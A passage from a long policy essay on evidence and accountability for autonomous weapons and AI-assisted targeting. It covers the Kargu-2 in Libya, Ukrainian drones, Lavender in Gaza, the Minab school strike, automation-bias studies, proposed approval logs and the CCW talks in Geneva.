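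The legal position is still unsettled. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. According to Steptoe, that law requires a bad motive, while the appeals court held that the law in its own case does not. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so the court's decision will not establish how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs.

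### The argument over "appropriate"

American officials have long argued, in Geneva and elsewhere, that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. A warship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so its captain has to exercise judgement when deciding whether to switch on the automatic defences. The commander of the loitering munition had hours. Requiring a human to approve every target could get the ship sunk, but a rule that allowed for the ship's defences would be too loose for farmland at harvest time. Reviewers who know each weapon can set a suitable level for it.

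This is a good argument for leaving the level to the reviewers, but it depends on them setting it well, and outsiders have almost no way to check. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review, which had then existed for seven years. Perhaps no weapon had needed it, or the results were secret. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

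The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which studied the 2023 version with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop, and it probably does. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) quoted experts who welcomed the directive's new flowchart and working group and saw no major new limits in it. But when a procedure makes clear whose approval a contractor needs, investigators also know whose approval to look for.

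The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism and still keep the word "appropriate" by publishing how many weapons its reviewers approved, rejected or exempted each year, and how many waivers the deputy secretary granted. These totals would not help an enemy disguise its guns.

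## Reconstructing attacks from outside: Libya in 2020 and the war in Ukraine

Investigators outside a military rarely see its approvals or logs, so they work from what an attack leaves behind. The best-known case is Libya. In 2021, news outlets announced that a drone there might have hunted people down on its own for the first time, a claim that went well beyond the few sentences in a UN report that prompted it.

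### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) monitored an arms embargo that several states were breaking. Turkey supplied the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia supported the forces of Khalifa Haftar. In March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and by early June it had driven Haftar's forces away from the capital. According to the Panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers, as did other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target.

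The next sentence, which caused most of the excitement, describes these weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

A weapon that doesn't require a link to its operator may still have one, so an operator may have been watching and steering throughout. The word "or" in the Panel's account leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out any particular attack, and "targets" could mean trucks rather than people. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, also notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed people.

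The passage doesn't identify any attack by place, date or victim. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggested that an attack took place in March 2020, but that is when the government announced its offensive. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date the Panel identified the Kargu-2 transfer.

Even the nature of the casualties is uncertain. An article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross, reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the source of that quotation, the phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which describes operating a Pantsir without its radar. The casualties were therefore most likely air-defence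 vehicles, perhaps with their crews.

### The evidence behind the sentence

The sentence about programming has no footnote. The next sentence, about electronic jamming, cites a "confidential source", and readers could easily assume that source supports both sentences. An annex on the Kargu-2 contains an information sheet about the weapon but no account of an attack.

The Panel documented another attack far more thoroughly. On 4 January 2020 an explosion at Tripoli's military academy killed about 30 students. Engineers from the government's defence ministry collected fragments, identified them as parts of a Chinese Blue Arrow 7 laser-guided missile, and concluded that a drone had fired it. The Panel reprinted their report. The ministry belonged to one side in the war, but another expert could check the identification by comparing the fragments with a known missile. The fragments also suggest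 that a person helped direct the strike, since a missile of this kind normally follows a laser spot that somebody keeps on the target.

The difference makes sense given the Panel's job, which was to establish who had sent weapons to Libya. Sending a Kargu-2 broke the embargo whether or not anyone used its autonomous functions. The Panel rated its confidence in some other findings, with labels such as "confirmed" and "highly probable", but gave no such rating for the claim about programming.

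### What the maker said

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. He said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone carries it out, according to EurAsian Times, citing a Nikkei Asia interview. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for the final order.

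The company's advertising gave a different impression. The Standard's *Robot wars may have started* reported STM's claim that Kargu drones could select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. STM also said that onboard machine learning let the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people.

The two accounts conflict if the denial concerns what the drone can do, as the Shephard Media headline *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* suggests, but not if Güleryüz was describing how customers normally use it. Neither account is good evidence, because a company has reason to exaggerate its software to buyers and to play it down after a UN report. Demir's answer is also incomplete, because he described Turkish procedure, while the Panel was writing about an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers.

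Outside experts could not settle the matter either. The weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had been. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles had taken part in the same fighting, so it was difficult to attribute any death to one weapon.

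*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says it is impossible to know whether the drones crossed the threshold of autonomy, but treats their use as proof that some forces will field such technology before it is ready. That conclusion holds for drones with some autonomous features, but if an operator chose every target in Libya, the attacks are weak evidence of anyone's willingness to let software choose targets.

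### Why the traces look the same

A drone like the Kargu-2 could in principle attack in three ways. An operator can steer it until it hits. An operator can pick the target and let the software finish the dive. Or the software can pick the target as well. The same airframe, camera and explosive do the work each time, so most of the traces are identical:

| Trace | Operator steers to the end | Operator picks, software finishes | Software picks and finishes |
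|---|---|---|---|
| Crater and fragments | Same | Same | Same |
| Radio in the wreck | Yes | Yes | Usually, for launch or video |
| Bystander's video of the dive | Drone dives | Drone dives | Drone dives |
| Control signal in the last seconds | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Operator's choice of target in the log | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the log in the last row reliably separates the third way from the second, and few outsiders see it. Video from the drone can help if it shows a person moving a marker onto the target. But the side that made the video usually decides which part to publish, and a box around a vehicle may come from an operator or from the software.

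Radio evidence can also help show whether an aircraft is carrying cargo. The Libya Panel listened to the crews of Russian cargo aircraft talking to air traffic control in Cyprus. When controllers assigned them 27,000 feet, the crews often asked for 25,000 because they were flying "heavy". The flight was too short to need much fuel, so the Panel inferred that the weight was cargo.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose investigators have recordings from 100 drone attacks, with these invented figures. Operators steered 30 drones to the end, picked the target for another 60, and left everything to the software in 10. The recordings contain no control signal in the last ten seconds for 3 of the first group, because the receiver missed it, for 30 of the second and for 9 of the third. The share of silent attacks in which the software chose the target is then:

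9 / (3 + 30 + 9) ≈ 21%

Detecting no signal raises the probability from 10% to 21% that software chose the target, which is useful but far from proof. Detecting a signal wouldn't prove that a person chose it either, because a drone can send video to its operator while its software chooses the target.

The design of a weapon sometimes settles whether it chose its own target. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto radars whose emissions it detects, without anyone having to pick the particular radar. A Harpy wreck beside a destroyed radar would be much stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than a Kargu-2 wreck beside a truck. The Panel listed a Harpy in the same table as the Kargu-2, but the Harpy attracted far less attention, probably because it doesn't use artificial intelligence to recognize people.

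### What a recovered chip could add

Investigators who find an intact memory chip can look for the drone's log, settings and software. If the log is genuine, a recorded command to attack a particular object would show that an operator chose it. The settings might show whether the drone needed approval before diving. The software's list of object types would show whether it was built to recognize people or only vehicles.

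The software alone shows what the drone could do, which is roughly what STM already claimed in its brochure. If the same program supports all three ways of attacking, investigators also need the settings from that flight. These may have been encrypted or held in temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. UNIDIR warns that even a weapon's internal parts won't always reveal what it can do.

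The best-preserved chips tend to come from drones that did not explode, which makes them a biased sample. A drone that lost its link and fell into a field may have been running in a different mode from one that hit a convoy, and it may have failed because of the fault investigators want to measure.

### Ukraine: finishing an attack without a link

In Ukraine, both sides fly large numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera. The radio link often fails near the target, because the drone drops behind trees or buildings and because jammers protect valuable vehicles. Manufacturers have therefore added small onboard computers that complete the final approach.

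The pilot marks an object on the screen. The software stores the pattern of pixels, finds it again in each new image and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. It doesn't have to identify the object. At 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for 20 seconds without needing pilot input, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target or for the tracker to switch to a similar vehicle.

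A person has still chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, and the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain why both armies bought the equipment.

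### Ukraine: who chooses the target?

Claims about software that also picks targets have mostly come from manufacturers and the opposing side. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had been used on a small scale to carry out attacks without an operator. If true, this would be a clearer case than Libya, because the claim concerns use as well as capability. But Saker had a product to sell, and it did not support the claim with a log or the details of a particular attack.

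Earlier that year, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the drone unit Aerorozvidka, had told the Associated Press that Ukraine had not yet crossed the line to fully independent lethal weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, thought they were an inevitable next step. Neither statement contradicts Saker's, because the company spoke nine months later.

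The most detailed evidence on the Russian side comes from a teardown of the V2U, an attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency described in June 2025. The agency said the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. It found a Chinese minicomputer in the drone with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a processor that can run neural networks in flight. The drone appeared to navigate partly by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

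Other experts can check the processor, and it makes onboard target recognition plausible. But the same module could also run the navigation, or follow a target that a pilot had marked. To establish that the V2U chose its own targets, the agency would need to publish the targeting software and the settings or log from an attack. It may have good reasons not to, since Russian engineers would learn what Ukraine had extracted.

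These accounts are stronger evidence of autonomous target selection in Ukraine than the UN report was for Libya. But none of them identifies a specific attack, with a date and a victim, in which software chose the target. They are also a weak guide to what either army was using in late 2026, because they date from 2023 to mid-2025 and an update can turn a drone that follows a marked target into one that finds its own, with no visible change.

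### How militaries investigate an attack

Suppose villagers, not the army, reported the attack on the harvester. Bo and colleagues describe the inquiries that could follow. Some militaries routinely assess the results of every strike. A safety investigation examines technical failures, an administrative one establishes facts and looks for wider problems, and a criminal one looks for suspects. Other states can prosecute war crimes regardless of the suspect's nationality, and international courts and UN commissions can investigate some cases.

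In the United States, a report of civilian harm leads to an investigation only if officials first judge it "credible". Autonomy could make that judgement harder. An army that planned a strike on a building can compare a villager's report with the strike's coordinates. The commander in the harvester example knew only that her munition had gone into a 24-square-kilometre rectangle for ninety minutes. Without a transmitted record, she couldn't confirm that it exploded in that field at 3:04 p.m. An official who searched the records for a planned strike there would find none and might reject a true report.

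Military investigations had problems before autonomous weapons. Critics cited by Bo and colleagues complain that recordings are missing, that investigators prefer military sources to civilian ones, and that inquiries treat each incident as isolated. Treating incidents as isolated would be especially damaging when weapons share software. If five units each lose track of one munition near a farm, five separate inquiries may find five unrelated accidents, even though all the munitions run the same program.

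### What autonomy changes about proof

The SIPRI study identifies access to data as both the main promise and the main difficulty. A machine can record more than a frightened soldier remembers, and the United States has argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate possible violations. But investigators need technical experts to interpret the data, and a state may not give outsiders the same logs it gives its own staff. The study recommends using the legal review, before anyone buys a system, to consider how understandable it is. This is sensible because investigators cannot add missing logs after an attack.

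Experts also have to help separate accidents from breaches of the law. Critics accuse militaries of calling too many deaths regrettable accidents, and complicated software gives militaries a new way to do so. Bo and colleagues suggest cataloguing the failures that such weapons are prone to. If the catalogue showed that a weapon mistakes farm machinery for guns, an army could not plausibly claim that a later strike on a harvester was unforeseeable.

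Lawyers disagree about whether autonomy makes it easier or harder to prove what a person intended. Some argue that the code is too complex for anyone to trace the harm to a human purpose. Others argue that the settings are a written record of what the user wanted. The second view is more convincing about intention, because a target profile, an area and a time limit are better evidence of a commander's aim than her memory a year later. The settings reveal little about what she knew, so investigators also need the manual, her training record and the warnings she received.

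This is one reason Bo and colleagues want more attention paid to administrative and safety investigations. A criminal inquiry into the strike on the harvester would probably end once investigators found that the commander had meant to hit a gun, but an administrative inquiry could go on to examine the testers, who had worked only in the desert.

They also argue that a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation would probably conflict with a state's duties under IHL, and that states should not develop or use it. Artillery could still meet this standard, even though a shell keeps no log, because investigators can examine where the gunner aimed. That evidence is lost when an autonomous weapon chooses the target, so it is reasonable to require other evidence in its place.

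### Sealed logs and military secrecy

One proposed replacement is a "glass box", which Bo and colleagues take from a 2013 working paper by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. The weapon would record what it did and on what basis. A state could seal each record, deposit its hash with an international body so that later changes could be detected, and open the record if an inquiry asked about that attack.

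Militaries have a serious objection to opening even one record, because it could help an enemy disguise its guns. An inquiry could reduce this risk by sending a few vetted experts to read the record on the army's premises and answer fixed questions, such as whether a person selected the object, whether the link was working, and whether the software had attacked similar objects before. An enemy would learn very little from the answers, but a victim's family would have to trust experts whose evidence they could not see.

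Missing records are a harder problem. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and the explosions destroy 40 of the logs. Five of the munitions hit civilians, and the logs of three of those survive. If the army hides those three logs and reports that 43 were destroyed, outsiders could not tell from the total that any had been hidden.

Records of a weapon's settings that are sealed before launch avoid much of this problem because they don't have to survive the explosion. In Libya, a single reliable record of whether the Kargu-2 needed an operator's approval would have answered much of the question the UN report left open. The army would still have to prove that the munition ran with those settings.

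The state that holds the targeting log would also have to hand it over, and the conduct of states during the Libyan war suggests that this is unlikely. On 10 June 2020 a European naval operation tried three times to inspect the cargo ship *Cirkin* for weapons. The Panel reported that three Turkish frigates prevented the inspection and that the ship unloaded in secrecy at Misrata the next day. The United Arab Emirates did not answer the Panel's requests for information about suspicious military flights.

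A court can partly compensate for such a refusal by relying more on indirect evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove directly who had laid them or what Albania knew. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay. An inquiry could apply the same reasoning to a state with exclusive control of a weapon's log. But in the same case Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to hold the refusal against it.

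## Human approval of machine-proposed targets: Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, software has reportedly proposed or ranked targets on a large scale, and people then approved them. The software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because a person still authorises the attack. These cases are still useful for testing how much a recorded approval proves about who chose a target. The log entry may not show how carefully the officer checked the evidence, since it can be the same after an hour's review as after a brief glance.

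### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an account of an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. The account rests on the testimony of six intelligence officers, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University. The officers said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's characteristics each person matched. Fortune (2024) reported that at one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it was only about 90% accurate.

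Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the list without checking why the machine had chosen someone or reading the raw intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". Another, B., told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", Common Dreams reported.

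Checking that a target is male catches the system's mistakes only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. If an officer rejects those 20 and approves the rest, 80 of the 980 approvals are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That figure is uncertain because the sources said the error rate came from a manual check of a few hundred names, and the rate depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the figure is also not a count of people killed.

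None of the six officers is named, and Fortune could not verify their claims. Similar accounts from six people are fairly good evidence that some officers worked this way, but they can't show how many did, or for how long.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, points out that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the system's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions.

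The Guardian soon found a video of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from data on known ones. He said his unit had used the tool in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such software existed, but it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed its output two years after that fighting. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch examined Lavender and three other digital tools and concluded that they appeared to rely on faulty data and could increase the risk to civilians, but it had no access to the army's logs either.

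Approving a name is only one of the decisions an attack requires. According to The Conversation, +972 described another system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked person went home, often to their family. Somebody then had to choose the time and the weapon, and judge how many civilians the attack might kill. Even if the army's analysts correctly identified a man as a militant, their approval would not show that anyone had considered who else lived in the house.

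### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders.

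The Pentagon's investigation began in March. Citing The Atlantic, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reported that the government had still not officially stated a cause by 22 November. What is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Those quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

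The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst wrote a remark about the changes, but in a tool that was not connected to the military's database for developing targets. Other people reviewed the building several times in later years without correcting its classification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

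The site was therefore already misclassified when it went into Maven with other potential targets. It became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said that staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, and that Maven did much of this work in several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though the officials did not know why staff expected this.

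Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The two accounts are compatible, since Maven may have done what the contract required while officers believed it was doing more.

People mistook a school for a military base, or failed to correct the mistake, years before the war, and a slower process using the same database might have repeated it. The evidence does not support the claim that AI made the mistake. AI more plausibly contributed by speeding up the process and giving officers a false sense that the data had been checked.

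The role of Claude, the Anthropic model used within Maven, is disputed. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed the school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that any use of Claude in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude". A human decision may be enough to satisfy the contract, but it doesn't show what that person knew about the building.

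A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Reuters report in CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission found that the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding concerns how the United States verified its target, so it would hold whether or not software had ranked the school.

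The mission wrote that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission thus treats recklessness as enough for a war crime, a question that Bo and colleagues call unsettled. The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. A White House spokesperson said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department rejected the findings. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which could be true even if the mission is right about recklessness.

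The Pentagon's report could settle many of these points, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate drafts of the next defence bill both contain provisions meant to force its release. The Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings.

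### How long each approval gets

The average time for a review follows from four numbers:

seconds per review = 3,600 × reviewers × hours / (proposals × reviews per proposal)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 officers work for ten hours, and two of them must review each target:

3,600 × 20 × 10 / (1,000 × 2) = 360 seconds

Six minutes may be enough to open a recent image and compare it with the description. But if one commander has to approve all 1,000 targets in the same ten hours, she has 36 seconds for each, even if the number of officers below her doubles. If she spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 hardest cases, she has about 18 seconds for each of the other 980.

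American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, but that rate does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, because staff had prepared targets before the war began and the public accounts do not give the number of reviewers. The "several minutes" that officials mentioned refers to preparing lists, not approving each target.

At 20 seconds each, the 37,000 names on Lavender's list would take about 206 hours to review, or two ten-hour days for a team of ten. At five minutes each, they would take about 3,080 hours, or a month for the same team. The officers told +972 that they hurried because the list was so long and most people on it were unimportant. But an army at war can find more than ten reviewers, so if their account is true, its commanders chose to approve targets at that speed. A serious review would have taken much more work. If reading the raw intelligence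 took two hours per name, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would have needed 74 days.

A commander can reasonably give a target final approval in 30 seconds if her staff have spent hours on it and she has good reason to trust them. The log would have to cover the staff's work as well, because a record of the approval alone would not show whether that work was done.

### Experiments on automation bias

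In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people with more time would disagree with the machine. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They gave their own answer first, then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser's competence and testing.

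People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introduction to a targeting system could make their judgement worse than no introduction would.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which more than 500 people took part in simulated drone missions. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of the images without its mark and decide whether to fire. A robot commented on each choice, but its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from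 about 70% before the advice to about 50% afterwards.

Most of these participants were not trained for the task, could not lose a career over a mistake, and knew that nobody would die. The closest evidence about professionals comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

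| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but the best group still got more than half of these cases wrong. A 2025 trial suggests that training in AI does not remove the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of AI training. Half saw correct advice from a language model for all six of their cases, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

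None of these studies measures the error rate of a targeting cell. Intelligence officers work in teams with lawyers, and they may know a region better than a student knows a simulated battlefield. But they may also be tired, under orders to find targets quickly, and less likely than a doctor to learn that they were wrong. The effect probably runs in the same direction for them, since it appears in both ordinary adults and experienced specialists, but it could be much larger or smaller.

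The experiments also cover only part of what went wrong in Minab. A radiologist who ignored the suggestion could still see the tumour in the image. The New York Times reported that the targeting officials looked at imagery that was seven years old, so an officer who rejected the software's ranking might still have found nothing to contradict the classification. The Patriot crew of 2003 was in a similar position, because the one check it could run agreed with the software.

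### What an approval log could add

A name and a time do not show that anyone met the tracing condition, but four further entries would at least provide evidence:

| Entry | What it could reveal | How routine could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened, with its date | Whether the officer looked beyond the summary, and how old the images were | Opening every file without reading it |
| Time from proposal to approval | Approvals too quick to include a check | Leaving the window open |
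| Rejection rate | Whether officers ever disagree with the software | Rejecting a quota of unimportant targets |
| Objections and the answers to them | Whether a doubt reached the person approving the attack | Answering "noted" every time |

The software could also use the date of the evidence as a fail-safe, refusing to forward any target whose newest image was more than a year old unless a named officer signed a waiver. This rule would have held back the school until someone checked a new image or took responsibility for not checking. It would require time and satellite capacity, which are scarce in the days before a large attack. The United States took more than a year to update its critical targets in North Korea after 2017, so planners would sign many waivers, but an inquiry could count them.

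A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. The functions could prevent another error like the one at Minab. They could also strengthen the expectation that the software will catch what people miss, so the log should record which checks the software did and did not run.

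Together with the system's error rate, the rejection rate gives investigators a lower limit on the number of wrong targets approved. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers reject only 20, they approve at least 80 wrong targets, even if every rejection was correct. A higher rejection rate is less informative because officers may be rejecting valid targets. Officers who rejected 100 proposals at random would, on average, catch only 10 of the 100 wrong targets and discard 90 valid ones.

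Dissent may be the most useful entry in an audit trail, because in the case of Minab it existed. The analyst's 2019 remark was preserved, but in a system that nobody approving the attack was reading. A remark should therefore be attached to the target itself and block approval until a named person answers it. Military doctrine also offers target vetting, in which officials review disagreements about a target and any new imagery. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

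A log should also record reviews that did not happen. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site, partly because Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have found the school. But an empty "civilian-harm review" field would have shown the commander that nobody had reviewed the site.

### When review becomes routine

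As the table's last column suggests, busy officers could soon learn to produce a log that looks careful without thinking. For example, a one-minute minimum per target may lead to many approvals after 61 seconds. This is a strong objection to using log entries as performance standards for staff, but a weaker one to using them as evidence after an attack, because an officer who opened no images cannot later claim to have studied them.

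Some measures are harder to satisfy with a cursory review. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images to test whether screeners notice. An army could likewise insert false targets among the real proposals. Suppose it plants 40, of which eight are women and the rest are men whom the raw intelligence clearly shows to be civilians. An officer who checks only that each target is male would catch the eight women, or 20% of the false targets, however long each window stays open. The army would have to ensure that a planted target could never reach a weapon and that the planted mistakes resembled real ones.

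Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the software's score, as the participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. An inquiry could then check how often they changed their minds and whether the changes made them more accurate. This takes extra time, and it works only if the software has not already chosen which evidence they see.

Third, a separate team could re-examine a random sample of approvals from the beginning, with new imagery and without knowing the first officers' decisions. If it reviewed 100 approved targets and found 10 mistakes, the error rate among all approvals would probably lie between 5% and 18%. The officers could not influence this result by clicking through more files. The team would need new imagery because one that used the old database would have passed the school in Minab again, as several reviewers had done before the war.

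## The Geneva talks of 2024 to 2026 and the deleted traceability clause

Most of the records discussed so far exist only if an army chooses to keep them. Between 2024 and 2026, governments in Geneva worked on a text about autonomous weapons. One draft would have encouraged states to make these weapons traceable, but the version they adopted in September 2026 does not mention traceability.

### A text that any state can block

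The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols each deal with a particular kind of weapon. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's mandate, as quoted by the United Nations (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". An element might be a definition or a prohibition, and the instrument could be a binding treaty or something weaker.

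Under the consensus rule, the group adopts nothing while any party objects. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Suppose each had only a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects would be:

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

Governments coordinate, so their objections aren't independent, but the figure shows how easily a sentence with broad support can fail. Universities, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can speak and suggest wording, but they cannot block anything.

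The best public source on the final week is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software. They contain obvious mistakes, such as often printing LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) as "laws", so the quotations below may be slightly wrong. Delegates also did much of their bargaining in informal meetings.

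### How the clause came and went

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, does not mention traceability. It includes a provision for states to ensure, through testing, training and instructions, that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but none to ensure that anyone can reconstruct an attack afterwards.

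The idea predated that draft. In September 2026 France welcomed the "reintroduction" of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also wanted to restore the qualifier "adequately" or "sufficiently", which it said came from the group's 2023 report.

All four concepts were back in the draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July, a date given by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The table follows the clause from there:

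| Date | Document | The clause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Absent |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report | All four concepts, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| Early August | Chair's suggestions | "Adequately" removed; the weapon's effects must be predictable too |
| 3 September | Revised draft report | "Explainable" removed; "adequately" restored, but only before "reliable" |
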